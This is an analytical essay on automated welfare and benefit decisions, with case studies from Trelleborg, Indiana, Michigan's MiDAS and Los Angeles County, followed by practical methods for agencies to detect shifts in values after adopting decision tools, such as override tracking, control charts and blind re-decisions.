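Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people in southern Sweden, was the first Swedish municipality to automate decisions on social assistance, the last-resort payment for people who can't cover food, rent and other basic costs. The municipality named its software Ernst and introduced it as a digital co-worker, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* (2020).

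Ernst is an example of robotic process automation, in which software follows fixed routines and operates other programs much as a clerk would. The municipality had a caseworker filmed at work and the same steps programmed. Ranerup and Henriksen followed an application through the system in a 2022 article that is also called *Digital Discretion*:

1. The applicant logs on and enters the household's income and expenses. Staff normally ask for supporting documents in only about one case in ten.
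2. The website offers an appointment, often for the next day, with a caseworker who deals with employment.
3. The caseworker checks whether the applicant is looking for work, and they make a plan of activities.
4. The software copies the applicant's figures into the case system, checks them against information from other agencies and confirms that the plan is in operation.
5. The software approves the payment or leaves the case to a caseworker. Refusals were harder to program, and the software began to issue them only in 2019.

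According to municipal reports, the software at least partly handled 85% of digital applications and fully handled 30%. A person still judges whether an applicant is trying hard enough to find work, and the software uses that judgment as an input. Caseworkers therefore lost much of their say over the money but kept considerable power to decide whether applicants meet the condition for getting it.

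The politicians and staff whom Ranerup and Henriksen interviewed saw clear gains. The municipality cut the wait for a decision from about a week to a day or two. It reported that 97% of applicants got a decision within a day in 2015, before the software made any decisions, so that speed came from the online form and a simpler procedure. Interviewees also associated the system with legality and accountability, because it applied written rules and produced standard explanations. One caseworker felt more neutral when deciding without an angry or disappointed applicant in the room.

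The municipality also reported lower costs. It cut the staff who handled applications from eleven to three. In 2017, 450 people stopped relying on social assistance, up from about 168 five years earlier, although the municipality credited its whole employment programme and not just the software.

### Where Trelleborg's values conflicted

Some caseworkers thought social services should keep the work when the municipality moved it to the Labour Market Agency. Social services had tried to help people through hardship, while the new agency concentrated on getting them into jobs. One politician conceded that perhaps not everyone wanted the activity plan, "but they get it anyway". Ranerup and Henriksen call this an "unwanted service". An office can improve its service by its own standards while its clients feel worse served.

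The municipality also showed applicants more trust than openness. It stopped demanding bank statements from every applicant, and a politician explained that people generally want to do their best. Yet a manager did not know how many applicants realised that software made decisions. A caseworker said staff avoided telling people that a robot managed their application and instead said "it is read automatically".

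Trelleborg planned to spend another 600,000 kronor on the software in 2018, and promoting its model to other towns took a lot of staff time. The town looked for outside funding and wanted other municipalities to share the design costs. Ranerup and Henriksen did not calculate whether the savings outweighed these expenses.

Engagement came last. The researchers counted 17 interview passages about it, compared with 69 about professionalism. Most of the engagement passages concerned publicity for the model, such as a newsletter with 550 subscribers. The researchers found no evidence that local citizens had helped shape the policy. Engagement may be weak in digital government generally. *Value Positions in E-Government Strategies* (Persson, Reinwald and colleagues, 2017) compared two Danish strategies written 22 years apart and found that engagement, already the least prominent of the four positions,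 had declined.

Most of this was open policy change, not value drift. Elected politicians supported the model, and it stayed in place after the majority changed from Conservative to Social Democratic in 2014. But voters could not easily see how the software applied the policy, which led to a dispute.

### The dispute over the code

A journalist, Fredrik Ramel, tried several times to get the software's source code from the municipality and then went to an administrative court of appeal. The court ruled that the code was an official record that the public had a right to see.

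Journalists at the newspaper Dagens Samhälle then also requested the code. The municipality passed their request to its Danish software supplier, which sent the code together with names, personal identity numbers and details of older people's home care. AlgorithmWatch reports that the release exposed the data of hundreds of people and that an analysis of the code "brought little transparency". One reason may be that the judgment most open to dispute, whether an applicant is trying hard enough to find work, is made in a meeting, not in the code.

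Simon Vinge, chief economist of a trade union for social workers and other professionals, complained to Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsmen in 2018 that Trelleborg municipality had not answered a request for information about its automated decisions. He had still heard nothing back by autumn 2020. The accountability that the municipality's staff described was therefore hard for people outside the town hall to use.

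### What happened to the time saved

Swedish municipalities often justify automation by promising that staff will have more time for clients. *Value positions in the implementation of automated decision-making in social assistance* (Ranerup and Svensson, 2024) compares Trelleborg with Nacka, Landskrona and Mölndal. All four wanted to make administration cheaper and give people more help to support themselves. Only Trelleborg let software make the final decision. In Nacka, which read the law differently, a caseworker considered each of the software's suggestions.

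Reports on whether staff saved time were mixed. A caseworker in Nacka said they had, although at first they had to retype applicants' details into another system. Mölndal tried the software on about a fifth of its repeat applications, and a caseworker there said staff had "more tasks to do than before". This was partly because of technical problems, which may have been temporary. But some staff in Nacka and Landskrona also found it hard to stop checking everyone's documents, which used up time the reform was supposed to free.

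In two smaller municipalities, Västerby and Sydstad (both pseudonyms), staff interviewed in 2021 said they had saved time. Västerby's caseworkers used it mainly to handle more applications. Each had 150 to 170 households, and one guessed that a caseworker elsewhere might have 30. They no longer met with clients, whom the municipality sent to job coaches instead. The coaches had what one coach called "luxury time" with clients, but they used it to talk about work and avoided discussing money.

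Sydstad wanted caseworkers to spend 30% of their time in contact with clients. Contact increased, but some caseworkers disliked having to meet every client monthly, including those they could easily have kept up with by email. They also complained that managers had not explained what the meetings were for. One caseworker thought the robot itself had made no difference. In this caseworker's view, the improvement came when the office stopped routinely asking for all of a client's documents, which saved time and made it easier to build a relationship.

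Automating an office doesn't have to weaken relational values. Västerby moved the meetings to staff with a different purpose. Sydstad's caseworkers became more supportive largely because the office decided to trust people, which it could have done without software.

### The case for automation

For someone who can't buy food, a payment tomorrow may be worth more than a sympathetic conversation next week. Faster decisions reduce the time people spend worrying about the rent, and an online form lets them apply without explaining their poverty to a stranger. Ranerup and Henriksen cite research in which some clients preferred impersonal online contact, though those with more complicated cases combined it with meetings.

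Automation can also reduce favouritism. Dutch officials once gave women smaller student grants, which a program would do only if someone wrote that rule down. In the only quantitative analysis in Busch and Henriksen's review, Wenger and Wilkins studied American unemployment insurance and proposed that automation could reduce the bias women faced when they dealt directly with "rogue agents".

Accuracy also improves where the law is clear. Software adds up a household's allowance the same way every time, and Dutch research found that decisions fully supported by software were legally better. Outsiders can also inspect a program. The court could order the release of Trelleborg's code, but it could not have obtained a complete record of a caseworker's thinking when refusing someone.

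According to Roehl (2023), in *Automated decision-making and good administration*, managers have to work actively for these benefits, while the risks can be expected to arise whenever an authority automates its decisions. Roehl interviewed 43 people in and around Danish public administration, who saw both opportunities and risks. Trelleborg's help desk is an example of the work needed. Without it, the online form would have been much less useful to people who struggle with computers.

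### Equal treatment of unequal cases

Critics can accept all of this and still object that treating everyone the same is a choice of values. Suppose two parents report the same income, rent and number of children. One has relatives next door who feed the children most evenings. The other has a seriously ill child and spends a lot on travel to the hospital. Software that uses only income, rent and family size will calculate the same payment for both. A caseworker who gives the second parent more is also treating people equally, but according to need.

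Swedish social assistance contains both ideas of equality. One part is a standard national amount, and the other covers reasonable personal expenses. The first suits software well, but the second requires someone to judge what is reasonable. If an office measures its success by how many decisions it automates, staff may come to see unusual expenses as a nuisance.

The law can also require an authority to consider individual circumstances. Roehl points out that the authority then can't leave the decision to a system that can't depart from its guidelines. Uniform treatment conflicts with legality in such a case, even though Rose and colleagues place equity and legality in the same value position, "professionalism". A reported improvement in professionalism could therefore hide a loss of legality.

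This objection is sound, but it doesn't show that caseworkers do better. They also choose which differences matter, and they may be more generous to people who explain themselves well. Automation is probably an improvement for the standard amount, as long as applicants can reach a person who can correct mistakes. The Swedish evidence doesn't show whether applicants gained or lost on personal expenses.

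### What the interviews can and can't show

Most of these studies asked people what values they were pursuing, so they are better evidence of the values people state than of the values they act on. Ranerup and Henriksen's first article draws on eight interviews (with two politicians, four managers and two caseworkers) and 14 documents, four of which were presentations promoting the model. Ranerup and Henriksen acknowledge that insiders may have been inclined to take a positive view. Their counts also need careful interpretation, because people might talk about legality often out of either pride or worry.

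*Digital Discretion* concluded that Trelleborg's system supported ethical, democratic and professional values from the municipality's point of view, but the study included no interviews with applicants and did not test whether decisions were fair and uniform. Applicants might have judged the system differently, especially those who had trouble with the website. At the time, between 18% and 28% of Swedes on the lowest incomes did not use the internet daily.

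Interviews can also miss critics among the staff. In Västerby, some caseworkers who wanted closer relationships with clients had already left. Those who stay may judge the same change differently depending on how they see their job. When Busch surveyed 125 Norwegian officials, the strength of their professional identity was the best predictor of how important they considered discretion. An official's complaint about losing discretion may therefore reflect how they see their job as much as what the software changed.

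Some researchers have gone beyond interviews. *Inside the Digital State* (2025) used ethnography to study frontline work, and the American child protection studies compared decisions before and after agencies adopted a tool, or with and without it. A similar study of Trelleborg could compare the town's payments to similar households for personal expenses in 2014 and 2018. If those payments fell while the standard amount arrived sooner, then service improved, as the town's politicians say, but also became less responsive to individual need, as critics say.

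## Is the tool the cause, and does the change run in one direction?

If Trelleborg's payments for personal expenses did fall after the town introduced its software, the software would be only one possible cause. The town had also cut staff and moved the work to an agency focused on jobs. Agencies often buy software while their budgets, managers or targets are changing, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the software.

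Sceptics can therefore offer a rival explanation, in which a legislature cuts an agency's budget or a minister demands less fraud, managers set tougher targets, and staff become stricter. On this view, staff would have done the same with paper files, and the software is only the means. Some of the cases fit this explanation well. A statistic led Blau's employment counsellors to neglect people who were hard to place, without any computer, and the Dutch tax authority would have ruined families over small debts even if it had picked the families at random.

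### Same state, same budget, different counties

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare offices that share a budget and a government but differ in whether they use the tool. A staggered rollout makes this possible because some offices get the software before others. Suppose enrolment rises by 10% in offices without the software and falls by 5% in offices with it. If the two groups were following similar trends beforehand, pressures common to both can't explain the difference of 15 percentage points.

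In 2007 Indiana outsourced the management of its welfare services to IBM, which replaced face-to-face caseworkers with a website and call centres. Performance problems halted the rollout in 2009, after the new system had reached two-thirds of the counties. This accidentally created something close to an experiment. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compared the two groups of counties using records of nearly 3 million recipients. A year after the switch, the system had reduced enrolment by 15% in food stamps, 24% in cash welfare and 4% in Medicaid.

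It also changed whom the programmes served. When existing recipients had to prove again that they qualified, the people who dropped out tended to be needier, with lower incomes and more disabilities. Among new applicants, the system mostly deterred the less needy. Four years after the state scrapped it, Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the counties that had used it.

Budget cuts alone can't explain these gaps, since all the counties were in the same state. But IBM's system combined remote applications with long phone waits and what Wu, in *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being*, calls a "zero-tolerance policy for errors". A caseworker who rejected every imperfect form might have driven people away too. Wu and Meyer's study is therefore strong evidence against the whole package but weaker evidence against the software. The Colorado and Northampton trials came closer to isolating a tool's effect,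 because they varied only whether child protection staff could see a risk score. They found benefits for children.

### The institutional ratchet

Dedyaev combines the two explanations. Politics supplies the pressure, but an automated system makes the result hard to undo, like a ratchet that turns only one way. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agency introduces a system that can both help people and police them.
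2. Managers have to show results in each budget round. They can count money saved and fraud caught, but not crises that never happened.
3. They therefore favour the policing side, and appeals may become harder.
4. Programmers and legislators fix the new practice in code and statute, so frontline staff can't soften it for one person.
5. Ordinary politics exerts no equal pressure in the other direction. Only a court, new legislation or a scandal moves the system back, and even then not to where it started.

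Prevented harm is hard to count because someone has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. If an agency pays the overdue rent of 100 tenants and 90 keep their homes, it may have prevented only ten evictions, because 80 might have kept their homes anyway. The agency would need a comparison group to find out. A fraud team can count its penalties without one, but the total includes those it imposed on honest people.

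Fraud figures can be politically useful even when nobody can check them. New York's labour department publicly claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in unemployment fraud. According to Dedyaev, the department could not document the figure when the State Comptroller's auditors asked for evidence.

Dedyaev judges where a system stands between support and control mainly by who bears the consequences of a false positive. If the state bears them, that indicates support, and if the claimant does, control. The main examples are Michigan and Los Angeles County.

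### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was in debt and under criticism before it automated its fraud decisions. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 and the state's auditor criticised it for not collecting fraud penalties for over three years. A consultancy, CSG, told the agency to change its culture, in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because it seemed too punitive. In autumn 2012 the agency laid off 450 people, about a third of its workforce, because of budget cuts (DeSantis, 2013, *Employers*).

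The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began handling claims in October 2013. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how it worked in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). The software compared claimants' records with the wages their employers had reported and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose figures didn't match. People with online accounts had 10 days to reply, and others had 14. If they missed the deadline, the software recorded that they had deliberately deceived the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same effect, even when the claimant denied intending to deceive.

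MiDAS then issued a notice demanding the overpaid benefit and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, collection began, first from tax refunds and then from wages. The agency also spread a person's earnings over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. In May 2014, an examiner opened a fraud case and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer it, and in 2015 the agency demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, but she was no longer claiming benefits and had little reason to read them.

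The best-known figure for the system's errors is 93%. It comes from a first review, which covered 22,427 computer-decided cases (Associated Press, 2017). The agency later reviewed all the cases in which people had not appealed, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed |
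|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Investigator, after a referral by the computer | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 reversals, and the agency refunded $20.8 million. It said that most of these people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. So the software's main error was about intent, which it had no way to assess.

Both groups of cases came from the same agency in the same two years, so budget pressure alone can't explain why the computer's findings were wrong so much more often. The comparison isn't perfect, because the agency may have referred different kinds of case to investigators. It also doesn't show that people were a good safeguard, since the agency reversed almost half of the findings they had worked on. Staff who decided cases used the same hand-written agency rules, called "logic trees", as the software.

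Bridge Magazine published the number of fraud cases in each year:

| 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,822 | 4,318 | 9,371 | 10,535 | 7,164 | 23,385 | 25,472 |

The agency had become much stricter before MiDAS, as the rival explanation predicts, with almost four times as many cases in 2012 as in 2009. The number fell in the year after the layoffs, then more than tripled in the first full year of automation. Part of that increase came from the agency using MiDAS to re-examine claims from as far back as 2007. Even so, a workforce that had lost a third of its people could hardly have produced 23,385 findings by hand.

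The fund that received the penalties grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM, a small business association. A state that has come to expect such income has a reason to keep the system that produces it.

### How long it took to reverse MiDAS

Dedyaev contrasts the single administrative decision that started the automated findings with the nine years and $20 million needed to reverse them. But the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched them off in August 2015, 22 months after the launch. According to *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a later opinion from the same court, she did so because staff had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. An agency lawyer had earlier advised against the fraud rules, but without success.

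The press was already critical by the time of the switch-off, and the federal labour department began a review at around that time. Still, the switch-off came before the court settlements and the new law. In January 2017 Michigan banned fraud findings without human verification (Associated Press, 2017). The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could seek damages, and in January 2024 a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. Compensating people took most of the nine years, far longer than stopping the practice.

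MiDAS also probably did not drift from support to control. The agency's rules treated silence as fraud from the start, and the agency began turning towards punishment while people still made the decisions.

### Los Angeles County's homelessness prevention programme

Los Angeles County also searches its records for people to single out, but it offers them money. Its Homelessness Prevention Unit uses a model built by the California Policy Lab, a university research institute, to predict from linked health, benefits and arrest records which residents are likely to lose their homes. Staff phone people on the high-risk list and offer four to six months of help from a case manager, with financial aid averaging $6,469. *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) puts the total cost at a little over $12,000 per household.

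In the data used to build the model, 24% of the people it flagged became homeless, compared with 7% of the whole sample (Los Angeles Times, 2025), so about three-quarters were false positives. That is not far below the 85% of computer-only findings that Michigan reversed. In Los Angeles, a false positive means the county helps someone who would have kept their home anyway. Dedyaev's indicator captures this difference in consequences well, while an accuracy figure would not show it.

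These errors cost the state money, but they also harm households that need help. Demand for the programme exceeds its capacity (California Policy Lab, 2024), so money spent on a household that was safe is unavailable to one at risk. The household at risk may then lose its home without ever learning that it missed out on help.

The Los Angeles and Michigan systems are different types, although Dedyaev describes them as broadly the same. Michigan's MiDAS contained no predictive model, and the court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Their finances also differed, with Los Angeles putting about $26 million of temporary federal pandemic money into its pilot (County News) while Michigan's agency was deep in debt. Comparing them therefore can't show whether Los Angeles avoided a turn towards control because of its design or because it had money to give away.

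It is also not yet certain that the programme works. Blackwell and colleagues compared 335 people who enrolled during the pilot with 1,285 whom staff had tried to enroll without success. Within 18 months, 1.8% of the first group had used street outreach or temporary housing, 71% lower than the adjusted 6.2% of the second. The programme's main outcome is the broader measure of any recorded homelessness, where the figures were 26.6% and 30.9% and the difference was not statistically significant. People who are being evicted may be harder to reach by phone, which would make the programme look better than it is. Dedyaev's statement that preliminary assessments show a substantial reduction in homelessness is too strong.

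A randomised trial began in February 2023, and its results are due in 2027. The researchers needed to enrol about 1,000 participants and then follow them for 18 months. Meanwhile, Los Angeles County (2025) has publicised the early figures as a sign that it is "on the right track". An agency can evidently win credit for preventing harm, but backing up the claim takes years of research. Michigan, by contrast, could total its penalties at any time. Dedyaev accepts this and concludes that the imbalance depends on what agencies choose to measure.

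### Weaknesses in the evidence for a ratchet

Dedyaev chose six systems because each illustrated part of the mechanism, so they can show that a ratchet is possible but not how common it is. One researcher did all the coding, and nobody checked whether another person would have classified the systems the same way. MiDAS is the only case of a full reversal, and the claim that reversals cost far more than the original change rests largely on it.

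Another limitation of the indicator is that it would probably miss much of the later drift. Dedyaev found that the side harmed by errors generally stayed the same once a system was established. The indicator is still useful for judging a design before launch.

Dedyaev also acknowledges that conflicts leave more documents behind than quiet changes do. This imbalance could hide gradual moves towards control or, equally, agencies that noticed a problem and fixed it. Scandals are easy to find, and researchers who rely on them will tend to conclude that reversal requires a scandal.

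### Agencies that changed course

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled. Doubts within government about whether a system worked contributed to 31 of the decisions, more than media investigations (24) or legal action (19). But many cases had several causes, and 18 of the 61 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition.

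The systems already in use are a better test of the ratchet. There were also 31 of these. Critical media coverage had targeted 17, and 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge. Between 0 and 13 ended without any of these, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Redden and colleagues found their cases by asking experts and searching public sources, so they would have missed many systems that agencies dropped quietly.

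Two Swedish towns are clearer counterexamples. Managers in Trelleborg and Sydstad cut back routine document checks as part of ordinary reforms, apparently without needing a scandal or a court order. Dedyaev's claim covers only American states and counties, but the budget pressures behind it exist in Sweden too.

Legislation can also be less dramatic than the ratchet implies. In Washington State, one of Dedyaev's own cases, legislators used the ordinary legislative process twice in four years to strengthen a programme for young people leaving foster care, at modest cost.

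### Which causal claims hold up

The strongest causal evidence comes from Indiana, where automation and outsourcing together pushed eligible people out of welfare programmes. In Michigan, political and financial pressure probably set the direction of the change, and the software greatly increased the number of people harmed. Nobody can divide the blame precisely between the pressure and the software, because the agency had ordered the software a year before the layoffs and may have cut more staff because it expected to need fewer.

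Incorrect coding in Colorado produced a benefits system that refused Medicaid to cancer patients, which nobody had asked for. The rival explanation, that tools only carry out what people already wanted, therefore fails as a general rule. But the claim that automation inherently makes agencies harsher doesn't fit the child protection trials or the Swedish towns.

A narrower version of the ratchet is plausible, and Dedyaev reaches a similar conclusion. An agency is most likely to get stuck in a harsh practice when its system can punish people, no official properly checks before the punishment, and the law increasingly makes people's rights depend on the system's output. Researchers could test this by following every system that a group of agencies introduced in one year and recording each tightening or loosening, whether or not anyone complained.

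## How can an organisation detect that its values are shifting?

An agency about to install a tool can learn more about its effects than an outside researcher can, because the agency can start collecting evidence before the tool is used on its first case. The methods for doing this are still unsettled. In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, discussed monitoring AI systems with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants lacked trusted standards and often did not know what to measure.

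An organisation can adapt older methods, such as file audits and factory quality control, to monitor for value drift. It has to infer the rest of its approach from cases where agencies noticed a change too late. A reasonable sequence has seven steps, though it appears to be untested as a whole.

| Step | How well established it is |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the competing values and keep a set of past cases | Baselines are standard in monitoring; writing down values is inferred from the cases |
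| 2. Match each legal term to what the software uses | Inferred, mainly from Robodebt and Australia's benefit cancellations |
| 3. Track exceptions, overrides, errors, appeals and people who give up | Many agencies hold these figures; using them to detect value drift is inferred |
| 4. Have officials decide some cases without the tool | Researchers have done this in trials; routine use is a proposal |
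| 5. Ask staff what they no longer do | Interviews and observation are established research methods |
| 6. Log every change to the model, prompt, threshold and manual | Standard for software; less so for prompts and manuals |
| 7. Decide in advance what triggers a review | Standard in quality control; thresholds for values are untested |

### Before the tool goes live

The organisation should write down which aims compete in the decision, and roughly how much of one it would give up for another. A statement such as "We value fairness and efficiency" is no use, because no pattern of decisions could contradict it. The invented housing office could write that it expects to grant hardship exceptions in about 6% of claims, that it accepts two days' extra delay on those claims, and that it would rather make five unnecessary payments than refuse one family in real trouble. Someone with authority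 should sign the statement. If the office later wants fewer exceptions, that person can amend the statement openly.

The office also needs a baseline set of a few hundred cases decided before the tool arrived, with the officials' decisions and reasons. The set should include the original letters and call notes, since a summary may omit facts that mattered. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of missing baselines and a shortage of reliable reference cases. A baseline is hard to create once staff have worked with a tool for two years.

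The old decisions show what the office used to do, and some of them may have been bad. A baseline from the Dutch student grant department would have contained smaller grants for women. Having two officials decide each baseline case independently also helps, because their rate of disagreement shows how much decisions vary without a tool.

Dropping the cases on which officials disagree makes a tool look better than it is. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke tried eight versions of the instructions and compared the results with human coders' labels. The standard version matched the coders 69.6% of the time. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight versions agreed, the figure rose to 79.0%, although no labels had changed. Officials often disagree about hardship,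 so an office that dropped disputed cases from its baseline would lose many of those it most needs to watch.

Next, someone who knows the law should list each legal term beside whatever represents it in the software. Suppose a rule lets an office "pay above the income limit" to a tenant who "lives alone" and is in "hardship", and says that it "may" do so:

| Words in the rule | What the software uses | Who might lose out |
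|---|---|---|
| "income" | A field for last month's pay | A tenant who received a one-off bonus |
| "lives alone" | A proxy: nobody else has registered at the address | A tenant whose former partner never changed address |
| "hardship" | A threshold: two months of unpaid rent | A tenant who borrowed money to pay the rent |
| "may" | A default: no extra payment unless the official opens another screen | A tenant whose official is in a hurry |

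The list has to start from the law, because the checks that missed Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations compared the software with working instructions. It should also cover the codes that staff use to record events. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes "Mr D", an asylum seeker in Australia who had won his appeal. One division of a tribunal sent his case back to the Department of Home Affairs for reconsideration. Another division then found that it had no jurisdiction, because the first had already dealt with his case. The department recorded the lack of jurisdiction but not the reason for it. Its system treated this as proof that he had never made a valid appeal, and cancelled his temporary visa. Listing the possible reasons for a "no jurisdiction" finding would probably have shown that cancellation was the wrong response to some of them.

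For a language model, the list should include the prompt. If the model is prompted for a claimant's "main needs", how it interprets "main" affects which needs the official learns about.

### Overrides

Suppose the share of an AI tool's recommendations that officials override falls from 12% to 3% in a year. The tool may have improved, the officials may have started to defer to it, or the agency may have made overriding it harder.

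The UK Home Office's IPIC tool, which recommends migrants' cases for decisions or enforcement action, has one-sided paperwork like Allegheny County's. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and have longer to reverse a rejection. The Home Office told the information regulator, the ICO, that it sets no targets for acceptances and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. Both accounts can be true, and the extra paperwork could still lower the override rate.

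To interpret the rate at which officials disagree with a tool, an agency needs to know how often they would disagree if they could not see its advice. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured this for a judge who decided whether arrested people had to pay cash bail. The researchers calculated a recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge only in randomly selected cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when it was hidden and 75.5% when it was visible, as calculated from figures in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

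Seeing the advice raised the judge's agreement with the tool by less than six percentage points, to three-quarters of cases, so the second figure alone would overstate the tool's influence. The advice also made little difference to the judge's overall severity. The judge imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the advice and 25.6% with it, although the tool's recommendations were harsher than the judge's own decisions.

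An agency with both figures can narrow down why its overrides fell:

| Disagreement when the advice is hidden | Overrides when officials see it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 12% to 3% | Fall from 12% to 3% | The tool has improved, or officials have come to think like it |
| Stays at 12% | Fall from 12% to 3% | Officials defer, or overriding has become harder |

Staff may accept an AI tool's recommendations because they defer to its judgement or because overriding it takes too much paperwork. To test whether the paperwork matters, the agency could waive it for a random half of its teams. If those teams then override the tool more often than the others, the paperwork was at least part of the reason staff weren't overriding it more.

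*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes recording what experts choose when they reject an AI tool's recommendation, as well as how often they reject it. If a tool keeps recommending refusal and officials keep changing this to a partial payment, the agency learns what the tool is missing. Summaries need a different measure, because an official who relies on an incomplete summary hasn't overridden anything. The agency could count how often officials edit summaries, or compare a sample of summaries with the original documents.

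### Appeals and people who give up

A low number of appeals can mean that decisions are good, or that people can't or don't challenge bad ones. Private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme, which mostly covers older Americans, often require approval before treatment. The health policy organisation KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that these insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and providers appealed only 11.5% of the denials, but insurers overturned 80.7% of those appealed, at least in part.

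Appeals corrected about 380,000 denials, and another 3.6 million were never appealed. People probably appeal the strongest cases, so the 80.7% success rate can't be applied to the rest. But if only a tenth of the unappealed denials were wrong, that would be another 360,000, almost as many as the appeals corrected. A successful appeal isn't always evidence of a bad decision, because, as KFF points out, the first request may have lacked the required documents.

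The share of denials that people appealed also varied by insurer, from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. An agency whose appeals fall should therefore check whether it has changed its letters, deadlines or telephone service before it concludes that its decisions have improved. It can also have someone review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, so that its evidence doesn't depend only on who chooses to appeal.

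People who give up earlier leave even less evidence. The agency can count unfinished applications, unanswered requests for documents, and claims that lapse and reappear a month later. Some of these people will have found a job or realised that they didn't qualify, and the agency has to phone a random sample to learn how many. A pop-up survey is a poor substitute. According to a participant in the NIST workshops, most people ignore such surveys and the unhappy ones reply.

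### Who bears the errors, and which groups are affected

Dedyaev's indicator is whether the state or the recipient bears the burden of a false positive. An agency can make this indicator more sensitive by measuring the size of the burden. For each honest person the tool flagged, the agency can record the days without payment, the number of documents requested and any money wrongly collected. If the average wait for a wrongly flagged claimant rises from two days to nine, the agency is making honest people carry more of the burden, even though the tool's accuracy may be unchanged.

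A total can also stay the same while the people counted in it change. In Yorke's experiment, the eight versions had almost the same accuracy, between 68.2% and 70.3%, but on 24.3% of the questions they did not all assign the same label. A housing office could likewise grant 60 exceptions per 1,000 claims before and after adopting a new tool, but grant them to people who write good letters instead of people who come to the counter. To detect this, it would need to break down the results by how people applied, and by age, sex, disability and ethnicity where it lawfully holds those data. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* similarly criticises insurers' published approval rates as too aggregated to show which services they deny.

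### Exceptions over time

A control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s, helps an agency tell a real change from ordinary variation. The agency plots a rate each month and draws limits around its normal level, usually three standard errors above and below it.

If the housing office handles 1,000 claims a month and normally grants exceptions in 6% of them, the calculation is:

- Standard error: √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.75 percentage points
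- Limits: 6% ± 3 × 0.75, or about 3.7% to 8.3%

A month with 50 exceptions is therefore unremarkable, but a month with 30 needs an explanation. A slow decline from 60 to 45 would stay inside the limits, so users of these charts often add a second rule, such as investigating whenever eight months in a row fall on the same side of the average. If nothing had changed, the chance of any particular eight months all falling below average would be about 1 in 256.

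The chart can't identify the cause, which may be something as harmless as a fall in rents.

### Deciding cases again without the tool

In a blind re-decision, officials decide a sample of cases again without seeing the tool's output, and the organisation compares the results with the decisions made using the tool. Because the cases are the same, an outside change such as a fall in rents can't explain a difference between the two sets of decisions.

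The simplest test is to have other officials decide last month's cases again without the tool's output, then compare their decisions with the originals. But the second group may be more generous just because they know nobody will receive any money, whereas the original officials had a queue of claimants and a budget. It would be better to have two officials decide each case again under the same conditions, with a coin toss to determine which of them sees the output.

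The contents of the file matter as much as what the agency hides from the blind official. If a language model wrote the summary in the file, the blind official needs the letter or transcript it summarises. If an online form had no question about hardship, the file will contain nothing about it, and both officials will refuse. The agency would then have to phone some of the claimants and ask.

Suppose a larger housing office, with a tool that recommends a decision on each claim, runs this check on 400 randomly chosen cases. Officials grant a hardship exception in 36 cases when blind and 16 when they see the tool's advice:

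| | Exception with the tool | No exception with the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception when blind | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| No exception when blind | 4 | 360 | 364 |
| Total | 16 | 384 | 400 |

Both officials reached the same decision in 372 cases, so the evidence about the direction of any shift comes from the other 28. In 24 of these, only the official without the tool granted an exception, and in 4, only the official with the tool did. Two officials will sometimes disagree whatever they are shown, but if the tool had no effect, about 14 disagreements should go each way.

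The size of the gap and its uncertainty are:

- Gap: (24 − 4) ÷ 400 = 5 percentage points
- Standard error: √(24 + 4 − (24 − 4)² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 = √27 ÷ 400 ≈ 1.3 percentage points
- 95% interval: 5 ± 1.96 × 1.3, or about 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points

If the office decides 10,000 similar claims a year, the tool probably causes between 250 and 750 fewer people to receive an exception each year. Comparing two separate samples of 400, with the same rates of 9% and 4%, would give a wider interval of about 1.6 to 8.4 points. Pairing removes some of the uncertainty that arises when one sample happens to contain more people in trouble.

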